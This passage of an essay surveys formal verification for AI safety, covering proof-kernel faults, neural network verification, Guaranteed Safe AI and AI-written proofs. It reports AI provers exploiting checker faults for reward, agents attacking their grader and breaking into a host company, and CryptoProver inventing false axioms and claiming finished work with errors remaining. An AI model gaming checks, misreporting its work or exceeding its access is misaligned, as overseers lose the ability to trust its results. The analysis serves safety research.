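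Some people who work on formal methods expect an AI system to produce a false proof of an important result, one that passes the recommended checks and takes experts days to expose. The Collatz disproof was an easy case, because mathematicians would have doubted it even if every checker had accepted it. Fewer people would look closely at a plausible theorem about a GPU kernel. Length also makes review harder. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has 13 million lines.

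Others expect more kernel faults but think experts would notice a forgery quickly, because a proof built to exploit one weakness tends to fail in other tools. The Collatz proof worked only because it passed a definition straight to the kernel. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected that definition, so writing the proof out as normal source code and reading it back in would have exposed the forgery. Quick detection is a reasonable expectation as long as someone is suspicious enough to run such tests, or the tests run automatically on every proof.

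### Provers that benefit from being believed

Developers train AI provers by rewarding proofs that the checker accepts. Suppose a model attempting a hard theorem finds a valid proof once in a thousand tries and happens to exploit a fault in the checker once in a hundred. Exploiting the fault then earns ten times as much reward overall as valid proofs do, so training makes the model more likely to do it, even if the model has no wish to deceive.

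Something like this may already have happened. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on a fault in Lean's front end. Lean reported success although no proof of the theorem had passed the usual kernel check. They conclude that provers trained this way will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three cases can't show how often this happens, but there is clear reason to expect it when exploiting a fault earns reward.

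Kang and Kim draw a similar lesson from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents first attacked the program that graded their work. A proof checker does the same job in a training run.

A prover that also writes the theorem can get a meaningless result accepted without any fault in the checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in total, and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions. One problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a sequence, but the formal version did not exclude 0, which trivially counts as a period. No N could satisfy the assumption, so a prover could derive anything from it. Lean's definition of 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers is another trap.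 People made these mistakes by accident, but a system rewarded for acceptance could learn to write statements like these, and every kernel would correctly accept the proofs.

When a capable system has a stake in the result, it is safest for people to set the theorem and its definitions before the system sees the task. The system should submit its proof as inert data, because a Lean source file can run code while Lean reads it. Several kernels should then check the data in a separate process. At least one of them should be kept out of the system's training, since a system rewarded for satisfying every kernel would learn the faults of each one.

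A kernel's acceptance of a proof also needs to be provisional. When developers repair a kernel, they can recheck every proof the old version accepted, which takes only computing time. Rechecking with a version of nanoda updated a week later would have caught the Collatz disproof.

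## What does certified training say about the trained model?

A developer who had every proof described so far would know that the gradients are correct, the weights converge, the compiled program matches its source and the proof kernel has no faults. Together, these proofs would show that training lowers the loss as far as the theorems guarantee. But many settings of the weights usually give the same low loss, and they can produce different outputs on inputs unlike any in the training data.

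### Three fire alarms

Imagine a fire alarm that takes a smoke reading s and a heat reading h and estimates the danger as w₁·s + w₂·h. The right answer is simply the smoke reading. In the training examples, though, the heat reading always happened to equal the smoke reading:

```
(0, 0) → 0        (1, 1) → 1        (2, 2) → 2
```

On this data the estimate is (w₁ + w₂)·s, so the loss is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. The two weights also have the same gradient, so every step changes them equally and the difference between them never changes. The starting weights therefore decide the result:

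| Starting weights | Trained weights | Training loss | Estimate for a smouldering fire (smoke 1, heat 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

All three runs satisfy the gradient theorem and converge, even though the last alarm ignores smoke completely. They also satisfy any valid error bound for new data, because such bounds cover only new cases from the same distribution as the examples, where smoke and heat are always equal.

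For a model this small, one can prove exactly which weights each starting point leads to, as in the table. The proof doesn't show whether those weights are acceptable, because that depends on what the alarm should do in a smouldering fire. For a large network, nobody has a formula for the final weights, and reading them reveals little about what the network will do.

### A coin at the end of the level

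The same ambiguity can affect what a system tries to achieve. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites this work as evidence that a system may fail to adopt a goal that its designers specified correctly.

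The reward was correct, since the agent received it for reaching the coin. But "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so a perfect gradient provided no basis for favouring either.

Zhang's convergence theorem for Q-learning does not rule this out. It guarantees the best values for every state only if the learner can reach every combination of state and action during training, and this agent never met a level with the coin in the middle. Varying the coin's position would remove the ambiguity in this game, but in a more complicated task, the developer may not know which features of the training data always occur together.

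### Formal inner alignment

Formal inner alignment is Leake's version of the inner alignment problem for objectives that are mathematical expressions, such as QACI's score. The task is to build a program that maximises the expression in a feasible amount of time and does not come under the control of an internal component that optimises for something else. Leake expects this to be much easier than ordinary inner alignment because the goal is exact.

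It is certainly easy when a computer can calculate the score of every available action. A short program can calculate them all and return the action with the highest score, and a proof assistant can check that it does. If the score takes too long to calculate, the program has to estimate it, probably with a learned predictor:

| Action | True score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
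| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A program proven to pick the action with the highest prediction would choose C, the worst action. The predictor is right about two of the three actions, but picking the highest prediction favours actions the predictor overrates. The more actions the program considers, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. The proof covers how the program chooses, but whether the predictions match the goal still depends on a trained model. A predictor that can plan might even distort its predictions for its own purposes, which is the kind of takeover that worries Leake.

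Leake also warns that publishing progress on this problem could be dangerous because it might advance AI capabilities. A method for making a program maximise any formula would work just as well with a badly chosen formula.

### Could a bug turn a safe system against people?

In 2020, Koehler's *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* suggested that experts in formal verification might help make AI safe. 80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, objected in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that although formal verification is good for catching bugs in the implementation of an idea, such bugs are not the core of the AI risk problem.

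Shah divided the work into first proving that a design has certain properties and then proving that the program matches the design. Mathematicians can usually do the design proof on paper with far less effort than a proof assistant requires. Once they have done it, he argued, a mistake in the program is very unlikely to produce a powerful AI that works against people. He struggled to think of any bug that would do this to an otherwise safe system. Even if someone accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, he expected people to notice long before the system was a threat. He accepted that a bug might cause a catastrophe in another way, for example by turning an instruction to call Russia into one to launch nuclear weapons, but thought this was unlikely and not specific to alignment. He also admitted that his case wasn't very compelling, since it is hard to prove a negative.

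The reversed reward sign at OpenAI partly supports Shah, since the fault was obvious as soon as anyone read the output. But the error that let Anthropic's reward code read a model's reasoning didn't make the model behave strangely, and it may have made bad intentions harder to detect. A system already working against its developers can also exploit bugs. Neither incident shows a bug turning a safe system hostile, so Shah's narrow claim stands, but it doesn't follow that bugs have little to do with the risk.

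His argument also assumes that someone has proved the design safe. Nobody can yet do this for a neural network, because most of its behaviour is determined by trained weights that nobody designed. A commenter who had done research with proof assistants questioned whether design and implementation can be separated cleanly. The commenter also pointed out that proofs on paper are wrong fairly often, so with so much at stake the design proof should be checked by machine too.

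A reader of *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* disagrees with Shah and thinks ordinary programming mistakes in a supposedly aligned AI could easily kill everyone. The reader adds that proving a C program correct would also rule out buffer overflows, so much of computer security would follow from correctness. This is a good argument for using proofs to defend against a system that looks for weaknesses in the software around it.

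Another participant in the 2020 discussion suggested a larger role for proof, starting with a definition of alignment under which an aligned agent designs only aligned successors. People would build a very simple first generation and prove that it meets the definition. Each generation would then have to prove that the next one does too, and people would check the proofs by machine. The commenter called the idea very rough, and added in 2022 that it was not very practical. Gödel's theorem is one obstacle, because an agent can't prove that everything provable in its own logic is true. The agent therefore can't approve a successor just because the successor acts only on proofs in that logic.

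80,000 Hours' *Formal verification expert* page still describes the career as potentially promising, but now links to the objections.

### Proof for the parts that nobody trained

Quinn, a programmer with four years' experience with proof assistants, argues in *speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof* that a mismatch between the world and the specification does more harm than a mismatch between the specification and the program. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proof, had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software by 1995. He wrote that when software failed, the failure had nearly always been traced to poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

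An engineer who works on software for self-driving cars replied to Quinn that developers can't verify billions of learned weights, but they can verify the code around them, which consists of thousands of separate functions. They can prove that a module doesn't leak memory, finishes on time, handles every possible input value and gives the same results as a slower reference version. The engineer would test the learned models in simulation instead. If the machine left the conditions in which the models had been reliable, the verified code could shut it down or switch to a simpler and more robust controller. Quinn agreed, and recommended using as few learned components as possible.

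This division of labour fits the evidence from deployed systems. For example, the fault that sent some of Claude's users to the wrong servers was in ordinary code, not in a trained model. But the shutdown rule is only as reliable as the tests that define the safe conditions. A fire alarm tested only on fires with equal smoke and heat would look perfectly reliable, even if it failed when the two differed.

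### Proving properties of the finished network

Instead of certifying the training, one can check the trained network itself, which is an ordinary mathematical function once its weights are fixed. Suppose the fire alarm's estimate must be at least 0.8 for every smoke reading from 1 to 2 and every heat reading from 0 to 2. The alarm with weights (1, 0) passes because its lowest estimate is 1. The alarm with weights (0.5, 0.5) fails because it returns 0.5 when smoke is 1 and heat is 0. The check distinguishes two alarms to which the training theorems apply equally, but only because someone thought of fires in which the smoke and heat readings differ.

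Larger networks are harder to check because they contain many steps such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0. Interval bound propagation is a simple method that carries the lowest and highest possible values through each operation. Consider this small network for x between −1 and 1:

```
f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

x         lies in [−1, 1]        −x          lies in [−1, 1]
ReLU(x)   lies in [ 0, 1]        ReLU(−x)    lies in [ 0, 1]
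sum       lies in [ 0, 2]
```

f(x) is the absolute value of x, so its true range is 0 to 1. The statement "f(x) is at most 1.5" is true, but this method can't prove it. For the sum to reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time, and the intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same x. The method is sound, meaning it never proves a false bound, but it fails to prove many true ones.

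Splitting the range at 0 solves the problem. When x is negative or 0, the ReLU(x) term is 0 and the sum is at most 1. When x is positive, the other term is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. But each neuron that can be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons can produce more than a quadrillion cases.

Another approach replaces the fixed upper limits with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, so:

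```
f(x)  ≤  (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2  =  1
```

Here x cancels, which gives the exact upper limit without splitting. In deeper networks the lines usually don't give the exact limit, so the best tools combine them with splitting.

### The 2026 verification competition

α,β-CROWN, which won the latest international competition for such tools, works this way. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

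The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | About 4,000 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which way to turn |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image don't alter its label |
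| Classifiers for 100 kinds of photograph | 2.5–3.8 million | The same |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of 150,528 pixel values don't alter the label |

The 94% is a success rate only for the problems in the main track, not for networks in general. Participants vote on which problems count in that track, and some designers remove the easy ones. VGGNet-16 accounted for only 18 problems, while almost a third of the total came from the sentence classifiers. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers before it reaches the classifier, and the proof covers only boxes of such numbers. It doesn't show that every paraphrase of a sentence falls inside the box. Frontier language models are also thousands of times larger than VGGNet-16, and nobody has written a comparable specification for most of what they do.

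Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this usually makes them less accurate. One such network classified 57% of test photographs correctly. The verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove for only 35% of the test photographs that changing each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 would never make the answer wrong. Across six networks of this kind, the tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check.

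The tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, which had a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. A false claim of proof counts as an error only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so others may have gone undetected. The organisers therefore include problems with known answers and hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, much as TorchLean recomputes bounds from outside tools. Rounding remains a difficulty because the organisers test counterexamples in one fixed version of the software, and results in very close cases might differ on another machine.

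Most of these properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs. A few problems also include a model of a physical system, such as a small drone, and the task is to check whether a controller keeps the system stable or safe. The networks in these problems have about 275 to 4,000 parameters, and the systems have at most six state variables.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about the effects of AI systems far more capable than a drone controller. They call approaches with this aim Guaranteed Safe AI. A *world model* describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

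Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical tank. In the world model, heating raises the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees per minute, and the specification requires the tank to stay at or below 50 degrees. From 30 degrees, the verifier approves six minutes of heating, because the temperature can reach at most 30 + 6 × 3 = 48. It rejects seven minutes, because the temperature could reach 51. If the true rate is 2 degrees per minute, seven minutes would have been safe, so the model is cautious. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows every outcome that can really occur.

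The verifier can check each proposed action without examining the AI's weights or goals, so the method could work even if nobody solves inner alignment. A controller with a hidden goal of overheating the tank would still have to propose actions that pass the check.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system never breaks the specification in the world model. A weaker one is a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. An estimate that becomes reliable as the computer spends more time on it is weaker still. They argue that society could then require a stated level of safety, as it does for other engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

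The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. A useful guarantee over a long period therefore needs an extremely accurate model, or a system that stops regularly for a new check.

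### Can anyone certify the world model?

A proof assistant can check that 48 follows from the numbers in the tank example, but it can't check that the heater really adds at most 3 degrees per minute. If a fault raises the rate to 5, the tank reaches 60 degrees after the approved six minutes, even though the proof is still valid. Andrew Dickson raises this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, as quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the proposal. His example is NASA's Perseverance lander, whose guarantee covered the internal workings of the onboard software but not the landing on Mars or a defective transistor in the computer.

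Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They would also include uncertainty in the model, so that a poor model gives a weaker guarantee. And they argue that an AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it can predict the world reliably, and if it can, sufficiently accurate models must be possible.

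Stating assumptions openly is an advantage because engineers can then test them. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker. An AI only has to predict the results of the plan it carries out, whereas a verifier needs limits that hold for every action it might approve. An accurate model inside the AI might also be impossible for people to audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect models of human behaviour to involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Engineers might also measure the error rate ε on ordinary actions, but an AI that searches for high-scoring actions may find the ones the model gets wrong, just as the program with the learned predictor chose action C.

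The co-author's defence adds monitoring. With the faulty heater, the tank reaches 35 degrees after one minute, when the model allows at most 33. A monitor can detect this and switch the heater off long before the tank reaches 50. A related design has a simple backup controller, and the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover after the next few steps. The proof covers what follows from the model, and the monitor checks whether the model still fits, so it was unfair of one reader of the defence to reply that monitoring would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The same reader dismissed the idea that anyone could build sound and useful over-approximations. The tank example shows that this is possible in a simple, closed system, but the hard cases involve people.

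Another reader of the defence asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could include a set of ways each person might behave, and that the verifier should require safety for all of them. If the set includes everything a person could do after reading a message, some response will be harmful, and the verifier will reject almost every message. A smaller set allows useful messages, but then someone has to justify leaving out the other responses. Monitoring helps less here than with the tank, because the system can't take back a message once a person has read it.

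## How do AI-written proofs change the cost?

Writing a machine-checked proof has usually taken specialists much longer than writing the program it is about. Language models can now do much of this work because a proof assistant can check each attempt automatically. The model writes a program and a proof, and revises them whenever the proof assistant returns errors.

If each attempt at a proof has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 60 attempts succeeds is about 95%. The proof assistant rejects the failures, so they take computing time but no specialist has to look at them.

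### How an attempt gets repaired

*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a program that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. The specification requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every number in it.

A model might write a program that goes through the list and keeps a running maximum, starting with the first number. It then tries to prove the program correct by induction, assuming the result for shorter lists. With the list [3, 5, 4], the program starts from 3, reads 5, and continues to [4] with a running maximum of 5. But the assumption covers only runs that start from 3, so the proof gets stuck and Lean displays the unproved goal. The model can then prove a more general lemma that holds for every starting value. Alternatively, it can rewrite the program to compare the first number with the maximum of the rest, so the assumption applies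 directly.

AI systems usually write the program first, and it may become clear only much later that the proof is awkward. Li and colleagues had models plan the program and proof together. On one task, deleting entries from a balanced search tree, one program-first attempt reached 6,344 lines without finishing, and another succeeded with 1,176 lines. The planned version took 1,105 lines and about 34 minutes.

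### The Signal case

The AI system CryptoProver verified curve25519-dalek, a library of elliptic-curve arithmetic that the messaging app Signal uses, according to *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026). Inc. Russia reports that this took half a day and cost less than $500, when the same job had taken three specialists five months, but it describes the work as verifying Signal's protocol, which is broader than the paper's claim. Signal's encryption depends on this arithmetic being right, but the proof doesn't show that messages stay secret or that the library is safe from attackers who time its calculations. A separate programme, Signal Shot, aims to verify the whole Signal messaging stack in Lean, according to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026).

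CryptoProver relies on Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Someone states what each function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its output. Verus turns these statements into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. Verus and Z3 are both in the trusted base, and together they are far larger than Lean's proof kernel.

People supplied the guarantees for the library's public functions, the mathematical definitions, a trusted collection of facts that included 48 axioms, and the order in which to attempt the proofs. The AI system wrote the intermediate specifications and all the proofs that connect them, without changing the library's executable code. This work took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99.

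Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the two durations are not directly comparable. The specialists' five months are calendar time, not hours worked, while the 11.4 hours began only after people had prepared everything on that list. The researchers also tuned CryptoProver on this library, which they chose partly because it already had a human proof. Two of them, Chuyue Sun and Clark Barrett, list the verification company &Truth as an affiliation. The team still expects a large reduction in human effort. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

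Their other test used a much smaller program, and there was no earlier proof of the same code to compare with. People first wrote a formal version of the standard for the ChaCha20 cipher. CryptoProver then proved that a widely used Rust implementation met it, in 15 minutes and for $4.14.

An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library's obligations. The researchers audited the result by hand and found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the AI had invented, ten of which were false. Another five caused proofs in other files to fail. The AI's instructions had forbidden both, but no program enforced these rules.

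CryptoProver now checks every round automatically. It rejects new axioms, weakened specifications, damage to other files and proofs copied from the project's history. When Sun and colleagues gave the same task to the same model without these checks or the rest of their system, the run cost $1,117.17 and stopped after 7.42 hours. The model reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained.

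### Other projects, and repairs

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort at Microsoft. The team proved correct 16,700 lines of Rust from SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, and from experimental additions to it. The proofs took 237,000 lines of Lean, or about 14 for each line of Rust. One early component took around six months. An AI agent now writes and verifies an additional algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review. Ho and colleagues don't present this speedup as a measure of what AI contributed, because their other tools improved over the same period.

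AI systems also do well when they can adapt an existing proof. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes about 6,000 lines of Rocq that an AI assistant produced in days with human guidance. A closely related proof had taken experts months. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), agents translated the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks and completed 4,908 proof obligations. An expert managed the sessions but contributed no proof ideas. One theorem lost two assumptions in translation, which made it false. The agents found a counterexample, so the team corrected the theorem instead of continuing to search for a proof.

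Proofs also need maintenance, because a new version of a proof assistant can break old ones. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 Lean projects that AI agents keep up to date. When the archive moved from a preliminary version of Lean 4.34.0 to the final one, 97 of its 191 projects at the time stopped compiling. The software assigned the broken projects to repair agents, and the archive compiled again after further work to fit the repairs together. Ilin says AI produced almost all of the paper after the first page, including these figures, so they need an independent check.

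### Benchmarks

Results on benchmarks of verified code generation vary enormously with what the AI system receives at the start:

| Benchmark | What the AI system has to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Missing proof hints for existing programs | 92.7% of 782 programs |
| Verina | Program and proof for a given specification | 77.2% of 189 tasks |
| AlgoVeri | The same, for classical algorithms | 48.1% of 77 tasks |
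| Lean4Commit0 | The same, for several connected functions from a real library | 22.2% of 108 libraries |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | Specification, program and proof, from a description in words | 7.8% of 6,870 attempts |

The DafnyBench result comes from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026). Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The next three results are the best that Li and colleagues obtained from four models, with limits of $30 and three hours per task. The models' developers have since released stronger models, so these rates probably understate what current systems can do.

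The last row is from *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), in which Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues tested their own system on part of the *VeriContest* (2026) benchmark. The best earlier result they cite for those problems is 5.5%. The rows use different languages, models and budgets, so comparisons between them are only rough. But *VeriContest* also identifies writing specifications and writing proofs as the two main bottlenecks.

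### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function can equal zero, which affects how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a traditional proof, because a printed version would be far too long for anyone to check. Claude had already written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

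Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the work on the hypothesis took about six weeks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that two independent checkers ran much faster, with nanoda taking about 28 minutes and con-leche just over 3 minutes. These times don't include compiling the 175,187 files, but they show that additional checks take little time once a proof exists.

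The Lean and mathlib communities confirmed the proof in a joint statement on 21 November. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that every file compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A third checker, lean4lean, also accepted every file. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some checks were still running on 22 November, including one of the complete exported proof with Lean's official proof kernel.

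On the same date the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge himself doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. People found faults in proof kernels earlier in the year, so agreement between several checkers matters more than acceptance by any one of them. Together, the completed checks are strong evidence that the theorem is true.

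They also depended on a definition that existed before the proof. Mathlib contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a few lines long, and the reviewers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. People need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is, but most software has no such statement written in advance.

### What should a sorting function do?

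Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a verified sorting function, and the system writes a specification that requires only that the output be in order for every input list. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies it, since an empty list has no elements out of order. The proof is trivial, and every proof kernel would correctly accept it.

The developer could add requirements one at a time. Each row shows an output that the specification allows for the input [3, 1, 2, 1]:

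| The output must | Allowed output |
|---|---|
| be in order | [ ] |
| be in order and have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| also contain only values from the input | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| be in order and contain each value exactly as often as the input does | [1, 1, 2, 3] |

Only the last specification forces the function to sort, but an assumption could still make that specification useless. If the theorem covered only inputs already in order, a function that returned its input unchanged would pass.

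The last specification also doesn't require the program to be fast. A program could meet it by trying every ordering of the list until it found the right one, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings. Li and colleagues added instructions about speed to two benchmarks because AI systems could satisfy the formal specifications with impractically slow programs.

A developer who knows only how many programs a verifier accepted can badly misjudge what was proved. Vempaty and colleagues used an existing method to have Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those guaranteed nothing about their output, and only 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. The example in the method's prompt also guaranteed nothing about its output, so this isn't a fair test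 of how well the model can write specifications. The 1.9% leaves out programs that state a sound requirement directly.

Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, which AI also writes. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of problems and 14.8% on another failed tests that the system hadn't been given. An ordinary test can quickly catch an empty specification. For example, sorting [3, 1, 2, 1] and checking the result would expose all three faulty functions in the table.

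Specifications can also weaken during a long project. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to help complete Isabelle proofs about a controller for two connected water tanks. The finished project compiled without gaps, but when the researchers compared it with their original outline, they found that 16 of 100 definitions and theorems had changed in substance. Some changes were improvements. But the main theorem, which was supposed to show that the controller met four requirements, now assumed three of them.

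A specification may need to change when the program changes. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), Shengyi Wang describes using OpenAI's Codex to update a proof about a garbage collector, the part of a system that frees memory a program no longer needs. The old proof relied on the assumption that older objects never point to newer ones, which stopped being true once programs could modify existing objects. Keeping the assumption would have made the proof easier but excluded the programs the update was for. Codex proposed a replacement, which Wang judged to be right. A later audit found the old assumption still in part of the specification, even though the proof assistant Rocq had already accepted the main theorem.

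Some of this review can be automated. Li and colleagues made small changes to working programs and checked whether the specification rejected the results. For example, a sorting function altered to drop its last element still returns its output in order, so it meets the specification in the table's first row, which shows that the specification is too weak. The specifications in Lean4Commit0 rejected 98.6% of the altered programs. But this method needs a working program to alter, and it can't reveal a missing requirement that the original program fails to meet.

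### The companies and their critics

Several companies hope to make proof a normal part of software development. Cade Metz of the New York Times lists &Truth and Axiom among the startups that want to verify the world's software using Lean. Barrett, who co-founded &Truth, told him that the methods behind recent breakthroughs in mathematics can be applied to software. Inc. Russia reports that &Truth has raised $70 million and Harmonic $295 million. Chipmakers including Nvidia are testing Harmonic's AI agent, Aristotle, which works with the programming language C and the chip-design language Verilog. Theorem and Anthropic have each reported using AI to find vulnerabilities in open-source software.

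Investment and customer trials show interest in the tools, but they don't show that the tools work on ordinary software. Finding vulnerabilities is useful, but it doesn't prove that none remain. The best evidence for Barrett's claim is CryptoProver's result, which supports it for code whose intended behaviour people have already specified.

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may gain a false sense of security if AI writes their specifications. Will Wilson, who heads the software-testing company Antithesis, points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware faults or users' mistakes. Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, but its own tests later found defects in the code.

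Wilson sells an alternative to proof, and Andronick and Klein sell expertise that AI could make less scarce, but the evidence supports all three. The water-tank theorem passed every check in Isabelle after losing most of its content, and testing found bugs in parts of lean-zip that its proofs didn't cover. This is consistent with the claim that proofs are getting cheaper, but a company's price for a proof is informative only if the customer knows who wrote the specification and what the proof leaves out.

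### Does any of this concern training software?

None of the projects whose costs appear above verified software that trains models. David Dill co-wrote both Certigrad and CryptoProver, but CryptoProver's results are about cryptography. The learning theory that AI agents have proved in Lean isn't about programs. The agents in the Racer project helped look for bugs in GPU kernels.

Cryptography suits AI-written proofs unusually well because its algorithms have detailed public standards, often with official examples to test a specification against, and most of the arithmetic uses whole numbers and has exact answers. Training software, by contrast, uses floating-point numbers and spreads its work across thousands of parallel threads. The tool that Ho and colleagues use to translate Rust into Lean doesn't support concurrency, so it would need major extensions to handle such code.

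Some parts of training software have short, exact specifications. Examples include the gradient rule for a single operation and the requirements that later words never affect earlier outputs and that a reward not depend on the model's written reasoning. A person could review each of these in minutes and leave the proof to an AI system. Proving that a whole distributed training run follows its specification would be a much larger job, and the effort needed to verify a cryptographic library is a poor guide to how much work it would take.

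## Would competing developers adopt verified code?

A company that trains large models has its own reasons to want correct software, because a silent fault can waste weeks of computing. But verification takes time and money, which could put the company behind its rivals. Whether it pays for verification depends largely on who would suffer from a fault.

Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose a fault in the training code would do 1,000 units of damage. The developer would bear 100 of them, through repairs, lost customers and lawsuits, and other people would bear the rest. Verification would make the fault one percentage point less likely, at a price of 3 units:

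```
gain to the developer        0.01 × 100    =   1
gain to everyone together    0.01 × 1,000  =  10
price of verification                          3
```

Verified code would cost the developer 3 and bring it a gain of only 1, so the developer declines, even though everyone together would gain 10. If the cost fell to 0.5, the developer would adopt it without any law or pledge, so the falling cost of AI-written proofs matters for adoption. A liability rule could also change the decision at the original cost, by making the developer bear more than 300 of the 1,000 units of loss.

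The developer's share varies from fault to fault. A wrong gradient makes the developer's product worse. If the developer bore all 1,000 units, verification would be worth 10 to it, and it would pay 3. But when reward code can read a model's reasoning, the product may work as well as before, and any harm may fall on other people much later. Left to themselves, developers would probably verify gradients and GPU kernels before safeguards.

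### A rival close behind

Verification can also make a developer fall behind its rivals. A month's delay matters little to a company with a year's lead, but a company with a two-week lead would lose it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

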